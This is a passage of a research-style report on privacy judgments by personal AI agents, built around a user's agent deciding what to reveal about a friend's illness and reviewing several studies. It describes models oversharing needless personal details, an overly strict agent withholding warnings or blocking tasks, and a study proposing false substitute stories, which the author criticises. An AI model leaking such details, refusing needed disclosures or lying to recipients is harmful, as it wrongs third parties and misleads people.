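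I don't see a similar fix for a fact that belongs to two people equally. Suppose instead that Dana and Alex have parted on good terms. She wants her friends to know why she has moved, and he has asked her to wait until he has told his parents. The first part of the rule lets the agent tell her friends, and the second forbids it. The agent can separate some of the details, since her new address is hers to give and his reasons for leaving are his, but the break-up itself belongs to both of them.

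The point about delay helps if Alex wants three days, because waiting that long is little trouble for Dana. If he wants a year, she would have to hide a large part of her life to spare him an awkward conversation, and most people would think she had waited long enough well before then. No default can set the right date, so the agent should show Dana his request next to her draft and let her choose.

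A tester can check how an agent treats such requests by putting the line "please keep this to yourself" in both Sam's email and the builder's. The tester then has a member of the dinner group ask after Sam and the neighbour ask about the builder. An agent that stays silent about both is letting anyone it writes about veto a disclosure. If it talks about both, it is ignoring those people's wishes. A good agent keeps Sam's secret and takes the neighbour's question to Dana.

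## What following the strictest plausible norm costs

Dana's agent could avoid most of these judgments by following the strictest plausible norm. It would send the group the new date and nothing else, so it wouldn't need to work out whose news the illness is or how much Sam minds.

The main argument for this default is that Dana can always add to a short message, but nobody can take a disclosure back. The agent is also guessing, since people in the same situation often set different limits, and Sam isn't there to object. If the message leaves out too much, a friend will ask why and Dana can explain. If it reveals too much, the group has no reason to complain and Sam may never find out how the co-worker heard. Dana's agent is therefore more likely to be corrected for excessive caution than for a leak. California's highest court reasoned similarly about recorded calls, finding that following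 the stricter state's rule put little burden on the caller.

Strictness has costs of its own, though, and they depend on how strict an expectation has to be before the agent may ignore it.

### Where "plausible" stops

Somebody might object to almost any message, so a designer can count an expectation as plausible only if at least a certain share of people hold it. The acceptance rates from Guo and colleagues show how much the choice of share matters.

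| An objection counts if at least this share of people hold it | What Dana's agent may tell the group |
|---|---|
| 10% | Only the date |
| 30% | Also "a friend needs me" (26% object) |
| 40% | Also a friend's hospital treatment, if nobody can guess who (32% object) |
| 50% | Also the hospital treatment if the co-worker can guess (49% object) |

At 50%, the agent follows the majority. The expected-loss rule is one way to choose the limit.

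Counting how many people would object can miss rare but very good objections. Perhaps one person in a thousand is hiding from a violent former partner, and a 10% limit would ignore that person. If a designer instead included any objection with a good reason behind it, the agent could find a reason against anything. For example, a burglar could learn from "dinner moves to the 19th" when Dana's flat will be empty. A workable compromise is to count a rare objection when the agent has read something that points to it, such as a friend's request not to pass on a new address.

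### How strictness grows with the number of people

Participants rejected all nine versions of a message, including the vaguest, in 12.85% of the sets of answers that Guo and colleagues collected. If the agent gave such a person a veto, it could say nothing on the subject.

The chance of a veto rises with the number of people affected. One person accepts at least one version with probability 0.8715. If five people judge independently, the chance that each accepts at least one version is 0.8715⁵, or about 0.50, so about half the time at least one of them rejects every version. With ten people, the chance of a veto is about three in four.

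| People affected | At least one rejects every version, if people judge independently | The same, if rejections cluster by message | At least one rejects a vague, anonymous message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% | 26% |
| 3 | 34% | 31% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 42% | 78% |
| 10 | 75% | 56% | 95% |

The independent figures are probably too high, because everyone affected is judging the same message, and some messages bother many more people than others. The clustered column illustrates this with invented rates. It assumes that 2% of people reject every version of half the messages and 23.7% reject every version of the other half. The average is still 12.85%, but more of the objections fall on messages that someone else would have blocked anyway. Friends also tend to resemble one another, which has a similar effect.

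Nobody has measured the amount of clustering. Strangers in the study agreed only slightly more often than chance, so the correction may be small among strangers. The 12.85% figure is probably too high for everyday messages, since every scenario in the study broke a privacy norm. But the chance of an objection to any particular sensitive message is higher than the chance that someone rejects everything, as the last column shows.

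A strict agent will therefore say less to a large group than to a small one, and almost nothing personal to a large enough group. The designer can limit this by giving a veto only to people whose information the message reveals. Dana's message would then need to be acceptable to Sam, and perhaps to the friend whom the group might mistake for the patient, but not to all six guests.

Some evidence suggests that people often accept not sharing something when it could harm a friend. *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (2015) describes a study in which 50 people each imagined appearing in ten group photos. They chose who should see each photo, learned that others in the picture disagreed about one viewer, and decided whether to give way. A fixed rule that let any one person block the photo matched these 500 decisions better than following the majority or letting the uploader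 decide.

But the veto was still too restrictive, because people who preferred not to share often didn't mind much. The researchers did better with a rule that estimated how strongly each person felt from how sensitive the photo was and how close they were to the viewer. It blocked the photo if people felt strongly on both sides, and otherwise followed the preference of whoever cared. The participants only imagined the photos, and the researchers were testing their own rule. Still, the result suggests that an agent should distinguish people who would merely prefer that it say nothing from people who would insist on it. Guo and colleagues can't make that distinction from their survey, because they asked only whether people were comfortable.

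### Sending only what the task needs

Strictness is easy to confuse with data minimisation. A strict agent shares only what the most cautious person would accept, while a minimising agent shares only what the job needs. The hospital's transport service needs to know when to collect Sam, so a minimising agent gives it the time, but a strict one might not. A weather service needs only the city, so a minimising agent leaves out the hospital's name even if nobody would object to sharing it.

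Agents often fail this easier test. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models 20 everyday requests that contained personal details, such as a request to check the weather near a doctor's office. They examined what the models sent to outside services, with and without an instruction to protect privacy.

| Model | Calls with an unnecessary personal item | With a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|
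| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

When the user wanted a day off, all three models told the manager about the user's panic attacks. These models date from 2024 and the requests were chosen to contain private details, so the disclosure rates don't show how often a current agent would reveal such details in ordinary work. But the manager only had to approve a day off and had no use for this information, and leaving it out would not have hurt the user.

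Removing unnecessary details may even help an agent complete its task. In *SPILLAGE* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), agents shopped on Amazon and eBay for invented people whose requests mixed useful facts with irrelevant ones. For example, someone looking for glucose test strips might mention a divorce. The researchers then removed the irrelevant facts and ran the tasks again. With one agent program, Browser-Use, the success rate on Amazon requests written as chats rose by 17.9 percentage points to 100%. Its success rate rose in four of the other five comparisons and fell by 3.3 points in the fifth. A second program, AutoGen, gained 7.4 points in one comparison and hardly changed in the others.

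Each comparison used about 30 tasks, so one extra success adds more than three percentage points. Browser-Use's own model also classified each run as a success or failure. Roh and colleagues also report an overall rise from 73.4% to 99.4%, but that doesn't fit their detailed results, where Browser-Use's starting rate was never below 82%. The safer conclusion is that removing irrelevant facts rarely hurt task success.

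The experiment also shows that a strict rule about what an agent types isn't enough. On Amazon, Browser-Use with GPT-4o disclosed irrelevant facts 905 times through clicks and other navigation and 182 times through typed text. On eBay, it disclosed them more often through text. If Dana's agent shops for Sam's hospital bag, the products it opens could reveal the chemotherapy to the shop before it types anything.

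Telling an agent to be careful does not reliably make it careful. When Roh and colleagues instructed an agent not to use irrelevant information, its rate of oversharing rose from 58.9% to 86.0%, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to those details. That test had only 13 invented shoppers. In a larger test, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (*PrivacySkills*, 2026) found that agents opened confidential sources in 30% of runs even though other sources would have been enough. A general privacy instruction alone made little difference. Labels showing how intrusive each source was lowered the rate to 24%, and combining the labels with the instruction roughly halved it.

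The hard part of Dana's message is deciding what the task is. If the task is just to move the dinner, the illness is irrelevant, and any agent that shares only what the task requires will leave it out. The agent has to decide how strict to be only if the task is to move the dinner without offending anyone, because it may then need to give a reason.

### What strictness takes away

The most obvious drawback of following the strictest plausible norm is that the task can fail. Li and Xu compared ways of protecting privacy in 60 invented tasks. They scored each request by adding up the sensitivity of its unnecessary items, giving less weight to items sent to trusted services. A weather request containing a cancer hospital's name (4), street address (3) and postcode (3) scores 10 if it goes to an outside company with no contract, and 0 if it contains only the city.

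| Protection | Average score left (over-sharing) | Tasks whose requests were still complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.68 | 100% |
| Block any request with highly sensitive data | 0.47 | 3% |
| Block only health and financial data | 3.97 | 37% |
| Rewrite the request to the minimum | 0.59 | 100% |

Blocking and rewriting removed almost the same amount of unnecessary information, but blocking stopped nearly every task. The comparison puts blocking at a disadvantage, because Li and Xu built their own version of that rule and 97% of the tasks contained highly sensitive data. It also overstates how well rewriting works, because a complete request may still be useless. When Li and Xu ran 20 rewritten tasks against mock services, 16 worked. The other four involved maps and failed because the program had removed the address the user wanted to reach.

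Rewriting also flagged 4 of 20 harmless requests and altered 2. The basic version would have done little for Dana because it treated the whole body of an email as necessary. Li and Xu had to add a language model that evaluated each personal detail separately, and this addition removed all the unnecessary items they had detected in emails and messages.

A developer can also train strictness into a model. In *PrivAct*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a reward that puts secrecy first. With invented settings, a message that leaks nothing scores 1 if it is fully helpful and 0.2 if it is useless. One that leaks a quarter of the secrets scores −0.7 if it is useless and −1 if it is helpful. A message that leaks therefore always scores below one that doesn't, but a helpful message that leaks nothing still scores above silence. They added the reward for helpfulness because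 they expected that stressing privacy would make models too cautious. Leaks fell by up to 12.32% with similar helpfulness.

Here the researchers gave the training program a list of secrets for each case. Dana's agent has to guess what is secret without such a list, so it can withhold things that aren't. A test that counts only leaks won't detect this, because an agent that sends nothing gets a perfect score. A tester should also include tasks that need a sensitive detail, such as booking Sam's lift, and count how often the agent leaves it out.

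A strict agent could ask Dana instead of keeping quiet, but some of its questions would be needless. None of these studies counted such questions. If the independent figures above were right and the agent asked before every sensitive message affecting five people, about half of its questions would be about subjects that none of the five would have rejected outright.

Withholding private information can also harm the person it is meant to protect. Suppose Sam comes to the dinner on the 19th while prone to infection from chemotherapy, and a guest writes to Dana's agent that she has a cough but is coming anyway. Under the strictest norm, the agent would not mention Sam's illness, and the guest might sit next to Sam all evening. The agent can write "please stay home if you have a cough" without giving a reason, and tell Dana at once in case the guest ignores the request. No study in this report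 measures how often strict agents fail to pass on warnings like this.

Finally, withholding a reason can reveal that the reason is private. Suppose that one change of plan in ten has a private reason. If Dana's agent explains every harmless change, the group can tell that any unexplained change has a private reason. If it explains half of the harmless ones, then out of 100 changes, 10 private and 45 harmless ones go unexplained, so an unexplained change has about an 18% chance of being private. If it never explains anything, the chance is 10%, and the group learns nothing from the silence. The agent therefore keeps Sam's illness private most effectively if it also withholds harmless reasons, such as restaurant closures, which makes Dana seem colder than she is.

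### Leaving out, blurring or replacing a detail

An unexplained change may prompt questions, and the answers can give the secret away. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of handling this in 792 invented scenarios, mostly with friends, partners and colleagues, or with institutions. Seven models wrote replies for a user with a secret, either freely or by omitting the private detail, generalising it ("a health matter") or replacing it with a false one that served the same purpose. Another model, playing the recipient, asked two natural follow-up questions. It then guessed the secret from the conversation, scoring 1 for an exact guess, 0.5 for the right category and 0 for anything else.

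The first two columns average the results for the seven models.

| Approach | Leakage after the questions | Usefulness (0 to 1) | How natural the reply seemed (1 to 5) | Rise in exact guesses after the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 4.40 | 6.2 points |
| Omit | 0.16 | 0.82 | 3.64 | 8.3 points |
| Generalise | 0.24 | 0.81 | 3.41 | 11.8 points |
| Substitute | 0.22 | 0.94 | 4.35 | 3.9 points |

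Xiao and colleagues conclude that substitution offers the best balance, because it kept nearly all the usefulness and gave recipients little reason to ask more. Generalising did badly because a vague answer narrows the possibilities while showing that there is something to hide. But omission leaked least for all seven models, even after recipients asked questions, and substitution ranked first only because the overall score multiplied privacy by usefulness. Language models played the recipients and judged the results, so real friends might ask more or fewer questions.

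Substitution also means saying something false. In one example, an employee who needs time off for a job interview tells the manager it is for a professional training session. Xiao and colleagues defend this as managing disclosure, since the manager needs only to approve the leave and arrange cover. They compare it to calling a therapy session "a personal appointment". The comparison fails because that description of therapy is vague but true. The manager might also ask what the training covered or offer to pay for it, and the agent would have to make up more details.

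They limit substitution to the user's own information and exclude medical, legal and safety matters. Yet in one of their examples, a partner asks about a named employee's disciplinary case, and the reply blames an invented colleague, Michael Torres, for a different incident. If the firm employs a Michael Torres, the agent has falsely accused him. Dana's agent could also make a false claim about a real person if it protected Sam by inventing another friend's emergency.

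Anthropic's rules for Claude already forbid such lies, and the gain from lying looks small in cases like Dana's. For health and similar matters between peers, the combined score was 0.795 for substitution and 0.751 for omission. An agent can recover some of that difference honestly by saying something true that is enough for the purpose. "Dana can't make the 12th" is true and tells her friends what they most need to know.

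### When to be strict

Strictness suits a message about something sensitive that nobody can take back, provided that waiting costs little. All of these conditions matter.

| Situation | Sensitive and irreversible? | What waiting costs | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group wonders why the dinner is moving | Yes | Some puzzlement until Dana explains | Leaves out Sam and the illness |
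| The transport service asks when to collect Sam | Yes | Sam has no lift home | Gives the service the time |
| A guest with a cough plans to sit next to Sam | Yes | Sam might catch an infection | Asks the guest to stay home, without the reason, and alerts Dana |
| The restaurant has closed for repairs | No | The group may wonder whether Dana is avoiding them | Gives the reason |

The harm from waiting can change over time. Dana can talk to Sam next week if the group is only wondering about the dinner, but if a friend starts telling the others that Dana is dropping them, silence has begun to hurt her, and the agent should show her the conversation that day.

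## Learning what people want, and when to ask

An agent needs a default only until it finds out what the people concerned want. Dana's agent can learn from her earlier decisions, ask her or Sam, or follow wishes that Sam has attached to the news.

### Predicting from earlier choices

Guo and colleagues tested how well 12 models can predict one person's limits, using participants' judgments of nine versions of each message. They showed each model how a participant had judged up to six scenarios, then had it predict that person's nine answers in a new one. Participants said yes 49.89% of the time, so a model that always predicted yes would be right about half the time. The table gives the accuracy of the two best models.

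| What the model saw of the person's earlier choices | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.87% | 60.57% |
| Six sets of yes-or-no answers alone | 65.86% | 66.64% |
| The answers, with each version's level of detail and identifiability | 68.69% | 69.41% |
| The answers, with the full text of the scenarios and messages | 72.45% | 71.98% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.41 points, the most of any model. Most small models gained much less. Llama 3.1 8B improved by only 3.4 points with the full text, and Ministral 3 8B improved by 10.4 but still reached only 61.61%. These weaker results are a problem for privacy, because a small model could run on Dana's own phone, while using a large one usually means sending her record of private decisions to a company's servers.

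Without any history, even the best model did no better than an agent that gave the majority's answer to each of the nine versions. The acceptance rates imply that such an agent would be right about 62% of the time. Six earlier scenarios raised accuracy about ten points above that, and most of the gain came from the first four. GPT-5.4 reached about 65% with one earlier scenario and 71% with four, but it still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong with six.

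For anonymous messages, seeing a person's history often led models to refuse fewer messages the person would have accepted but approve more the person would have rejected. For detailed messages that named someone, many models did the opposite. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer errors of both kinds with the history on all nine versions.

An agent can become more accurate and still do more harm. Suppose that, over 100 decisions, using a person's history prevents 12 wrong refusals but causes 5 wrong disclosures. The agent's accuracy rises by 7 percentage points. But if a wrong disclosure does three times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the 5 disclosures do as much harm as 15 refusals, which is more than the harm prevented.

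Guo and colleagues also examined 433 predictions in which a model got all nine answers wrong. In one, a coach tells a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. GPT-5.4 predicted nine refusals based on the participant's usual strictness about professionals, but the participant had accepted every version. In another, John describes his own finances. The model predicted nine acceptances on the grounds that people may share their own information, but the participant had refused every version.

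In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) let a model act only when it was confident. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each time the assistant requested an item of data, participants could allow it always, allow it once, refuse it once or refuse it forever. The researchers combined a language model that read a person's own choices with a program that found other people who had chosen similarly.

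The combination predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When it answered only the requests it was most confident about, it was right 94.4% of the time but covered only 25.9% of them. Participants had allowed the request in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions, so a program that allowed everything would have been right 69.3% of the time. With no history, the model did worse than that, at 66.9%, but adding choices from one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

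The test also left out cases where participants wanted the assistant to ask again, because it used only the "always" and "never" answers. When a task needed the data, participants gave one of those two answers only about 45% of the time.

A record of choices also contains mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they allowed the assistant access to it about 78% of the time. An agent that learns from these choices will learn to over-share. Some people are also hard to predict from a few decisions. One participant shared freely for travel and health but usually refused in finance and shopping, and the model predicted that person's choices correctly 49.0% of the time.

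### Acting only when an earlier decision settles the matter

*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* describes a method called ARIEL, which decides for the user only if an earlier decision implies the answer. It works as follows:

1. Write each earlier request as the five parameters of contextual integrity and add the user's answer.
2. Have a language model arrange the possible values of each parameter, except the subject, on a ladder. Information runs from least to most sensitive, for example, and recipients from most to least trusted. The model relies on the user's own answers where it can and on general norms elsewhere.
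3. When a new request arrives, find the earlier ones that differ from it in at most one parameter.
4. Compare the differing values on the ladder. A yes carries over to anything on the same rung or a lower one. A no carries over to anything on the same rung or a higher one.
5. Count the answers that carry over and follow the majority. If there is a tie, or nothing carries over, ask the user.

Suppose Dana once let her agent tell her book club that she had stayed home with a migraine, but refused to let it tell her manager.

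| New request, about Dana | Nearest earlier decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the book club that she has a cold | Yes to the migraine, which is more sensitive | Share |
| Tell the book club about an operation | Yes to the migraine, which is less sensitive | Ask |
| Tell her sister about the migraine | Yes to the book club, which she trusts less | Share |
| Tell her manager about an operation | No to the migraine, which is less sensitive | Withhold |
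| Tell her manager that she has a cold | No to the migraine, which is more sensitive | Ask |

ARIEL's developers tested it on 500 participants from a survey about smart-home assistants and 302 from the university survey described earlier. For each person, they used 60 answers as history and predicted 10 others. The score in the table combines the share of predicted yeses that were right with the share of true yeses that the method found, and 100 is perfect.

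| Method, using GPT-5 | Smart home | University |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the earlier answers and may say it can't decide | 80.0 | 74.4 |
| ARIEL | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| Share of requests that ARIEL left to the user | 24% | 47% |

The paper's headline 40.6% cut in error is for the university column, where the distance from a perfect score fell from 25.6 to 15.2. But the scores leave out requests that a method passed to the user, and ARIEL passed on far more of them. Without ARIEL's ladders, and with no option to decline, GPT-5 scored 79.0 and 74.0 on all the requests, but 85.7 and 82.0 on those that ARIEL settled. Most of the improvement therefore came from recognising which requests to pass to the user. That is still useful, because plain GPT-5, when allowed to answer "undecided", did so for only 2% of the university requests.

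The developers also examined 20 of ARIEL's mistakes on the smart-home data. Ten came from a badly ordered ladder, for instance because "housemates" had appeared only once in someone's history. Five came from placing a value on the wrong rung, and in the other five the person had contradicted an earlier answer. One participant refused to share bank details with a finance app for making transactions, then agreed to share them with the same app for no stated purpose. A single ladder also can't represent an order that changes with the recipient, as when a user puts her income above her Social Security number for a parent but below it for a friend.

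### Finding the question that settles a case

When no earlier decision applies, the agent has to choose what to ask. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the missing facts behind models' wrong judgments. In one example, an insurance agent sends clients' insurance information to a co-worker over Slack, a workplace chat service. The original dataset treated this as a violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved it, assuming without any support in the description that the firm allowed such messages on Slack.

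The researchers read models' explanations for such judgments and found nine kinds of assumption, including whether the subject had consented, whether the recipient had authority to see the information, and whether the channel was suitable. They then built Camber, a framework that adds a fact of each kind to a scenario and checks whether judgments improve. The table shows some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on 986 information flows, half of them acceptable.

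| What the model had to go on | Share of approved flows that were acceptable | Share of acceptable flows it approved |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | 86.5% | 69.0% |
| The situation and an instruction to consider privacy norms | 91.3% | 40.6% |
| The situation and a neutral detail about the condition of sharing | 83.0% | 69.4% |
| The situation and a telling detail about that condition | 99.8% | 88.8% |

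The instruction mostly made the model refuse more, and the neutral detail hardly helped, but a relevant fact improved both figures. Of the nine kinds of fact, consent helped all three models most on these information flows. The doubts a model stated were a poor guide to which clarification would help, since clarifying the point it had mentioned helped no more than clarifying a different one.

These results show the most that a good question could achieve, because Yi and colleagues had a language model write the added facts to fit the correct answer instead of asking users. A real user may not know the answer or may get it wrong. The models also date from early 2025. Still, the finding suggests that Dana's agent should ask, "Has Sam said that the dinner group may know?" rather than, "Is it okay to send this?"

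The agent can use the expected-loss rule to decide whether a question is worth the interruption. If it doesn't ask, the expected loss from its best guess is the smaller of *p* × *L* (sharing when someone objects) and (1 − *p*) × *w* (withholding when nobody would have objected). A true answer removes that loss, so the agent should ask when the loss from interrupting is smaller.

For "a friend needs me", with *p* at 0.26 and *L* at 2*w*, the expected loss is 0.52*w* from sharing and 0.74*w* from withholding. A question is worth asking if it bothers Dana less than about half as much as her friends would mind getting no reason. For a restaurant closure, with *p* at perhaps 0.01, the best guess has an expected loss of only 0.02*w*, so the agent shouldn't ask. The calculation assumes that the person asked knows the answer. If Dana has no idea what Sam would accept, the only benefit of asking her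 is that she might find out.

### Handing back control when something looks risky

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent that has to ask the user about some messages with one that has to ask about all of them. The 450 participants, all in the United States, supplied real personal details, including some that they didn't want the others in a conversation to learn. An agent then spoke for each of them in a group chat about a work update or a family trip, while software played the other members.

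The researchers varied how much the agent could read and how freely it could act. Some agents had all the participant's details, some had only those the participant hadn't marked as sensitive, and some had none. Some waited for approval of every message, some sent every message without approval, and some let the participant decide only when a detector found something sensitive.

Participants whose agents could read everything worried more about privacy and trusted the agent less. Both effects were smaller when the agent handed control back at risky moments, apparently because people felt more in control. These participants felt more in control than those who approved every message, although they reviewed fewer messages.

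Participants with the hand-back agent were also the most likely to correctly identify whether the agent had leaked something, at 68%, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched. With about 150 people in each group, chance could easily produce a six-point gap, so this is weak evidence that fewer reviews make people more alert.

There is stronger evidence that people miss leaks. Among participants whose agents could read everything, only 62.7% noticed that the messages contained details they had marked as sensitive. This fits the earlier study by Zhang, Guo and Li, in which nearly half the participants preferred an agent's leaky reply to their own or thought both were good. People might miss even more leaks of a friend's secrets, but the 2025 experiment involved only the participants' own secrets.

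Across 2,250 messages, the detector gave three false alarms and missed 61 of the messages that contained sensitive information, about one in six. Participants who experienced a missed warning reported less trust. A hand-back agent therefore still needs a cautious default for messages the detector misses.

A warning would probably work better if it named the person and the fact. If the agent asks only "Send this message?", Dana is likely to check the date and the spelling but overlook what the message reveals about Sam. The agent could instead ask, "This tells Sam's co-worker that Sam is ill. Has Sam agreed?" Zhang and colleagues didn't compare wordings, but they found that control alone leaves many leaks unnoticed, which is a good reason to test different wordings.

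### Wishes that travel with the information

Sam could save everyone a question by attaching a wish to the email. A person can do this in words, such as "please keep this to yourself", or software can do it with a signal that another agent reads automatically. Kochar and colleagues trace the history of such signals on the web:

- **P3P** let websites describe their data practices in a form that browsers could read. Nobody enforced it, and few sites adopted it.
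- **Do Not Track** let browsers ask websites not to follow their users. It relied on companies to regulate themselves and failed for the same reason.
- **Global Privacy Control** tells websites not to sell or share a visitor's data. California law gives it force and will require every browser to offer it from 2027. Attorneys general in three states have taken enforcement action, and compliance is improving slowly.

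Agents make such signals harder to pass on. A browser can attach a signal to each request it sends, but an agent may hand a task to a second agent, which hands part of it to a third. In Kochar and colleagues' example, a user asks one agent to book a trip, and her name and dates reach a travel agent, a hotel agent and a booking system. She probably knows about only the agent she asked. Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes to show how the protocols agents already use to exchange data could carry preferences along such chains. In their own products, 16 of the 22 companies they audited used the leading protocol for connecting agents to tools, but only five used the one for connecting agents to each other.

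Global Privacy Control works because the law gives consumers rights against businesses. A signal from Sam to Dana's agent may lack that legal backing. In the EU, the household exemption probably means that Dana owes Sam no similar legal duty for a private message, so the signal would work only if developers chose to honor it, as with Do Not Track. Sam would also need software that can send the signal, and would have to foresee which news might spread.

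People can state their wishes in plain words without a special protocol, and prompting helped the models in *NormAct* follow social norms. But an agent that obeys every stated wish can be misled, as Arif and colleagues' models were by false customs. The agent should give weight to Sam's wish because it came from Sam and concerns Sam's own news. It should give much less weight to a guest's claim that "Sam doesn't mind".

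### A week of Dana's agent

Suppose that the week before Sam's treatment goes as follows.

| Day | What happens | What the agent has to go on | What it does | Whom it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A restaurant wants a phone number for a booking | Dana has given hers to two other restaurants | Gives the number | Nobody |
| Tuesday | The book club asks why Dana was away; she had a cold | She let it mention a migraine | Says that she had a cold | Nobody |
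| Wednesday | The club asks why she will miss the next meeting; she is having a small operation | Nothing she has decided covers an operation | Waits | Dana |
| Thursday | A dinner guest writes, "Is Sam all right?" | Sam's email doesn't mention the group | Leaves the message for Dana | Dana, who can ask Sam |
| Friday | Maya wants Tom's new address | Tom sent it only to Dana | Waits | Tom |
| Saturday | The hospital's transport service asks when to collect Sam | The service needs the time and is the right recipient | Gives the time | Nobody |
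| Sunday | Sam tells Dana that friends may know, but nobody at work | Sam's own words | Records them, and still tells the dinner group nothing | Nobody |

The agent can write to Tom itself, because he would learn only that Maya wants his address. If he has a reason to avoid her, he will be glad to know. The agent shouldn't write to Sam itself, because a permission request from software would be a poor message to get in the week before chemotherapy, and it would show Sam that the software had read the email. Sam confided in Dana, so Dana should decide whether to ask and in what words.

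Asking can also leak the secret. If the agent replied to Thursday's guest with "Has Sam told you anything?", the guest would know there was something to tell. Even "I'd have to check with Dana" gives a hint. The agent should therefore ask only people who already know the fact.

Sam's permission on Sunday covers friends, but the dinner group includes Sam's co-worker. The agent can't tell the whole group, so Dana may want to tell the others in person. The agent should record that "Sam said on Sunday that friends may know, but not colleagues", rather than the inaccurate "Sam is open about the treatment", so that it can act correctly the next time somebody asks. Anything Sam says later should override this record.

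### Learning about Sam from Dana

However well the agent learns, its worst mistake is still to apply Dana's habits to Sam's secrets.

This could happen with ARIEL. Its developers tested it on requests where the subject never changes, so it has no ladder for the subject. In a ladder that Gemini 2.5 Pro built for one participant, the top rung was "Highly sensitive health and medical data." Suppose Dana lets her agent tell the dinner group about her own operation, and a developer then uses the method on her whole inbox without checking the subject. Sam's chemotherapy would be on the same rung as her operation, with the same sender, recipients and purpose, so the agent would apply Dana's permission to it and tell the group without asking.

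The remedy is to require an exact match on the subject. The agent then can't infer anything about Sam from Dana's decisions about herself, and has to rely on Sam's wishes or the context's norm. The other methods need the same restriction. Guo and colleagues' participants each kept one role throughout, so the 72% accuracy doesn't measure how well Dana's answers would predict Sam's. Finding other people who choose as Dana does, as Wu and colleagues did, doesn't help the agent learn what Sam wants either.

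An agent should be similarly careful about learning from approvals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn people's preferences partly from how they review messages. That is reasonable for messages about the user, if the agent allows for mistakes. But suppose Dana overlooks Sam's name in four of ten drafts and presses send. An agent that counts each click as a choice will record that she approved disclosing her friend's illness four times, and will be more likely to disclose it again. It should not use those clicks to learn what it may share about Sam, since Dana may not have noticed the name and Sam had no part in the decision.

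A tester can check whether an agent infers Sam's privacy preferences from Dana's by making the same dinner request after zero, five and twenty earlier messages in which Dana talks freely about her own health. The agent is doing so if it mentions Sam's illness more often as the history grows.
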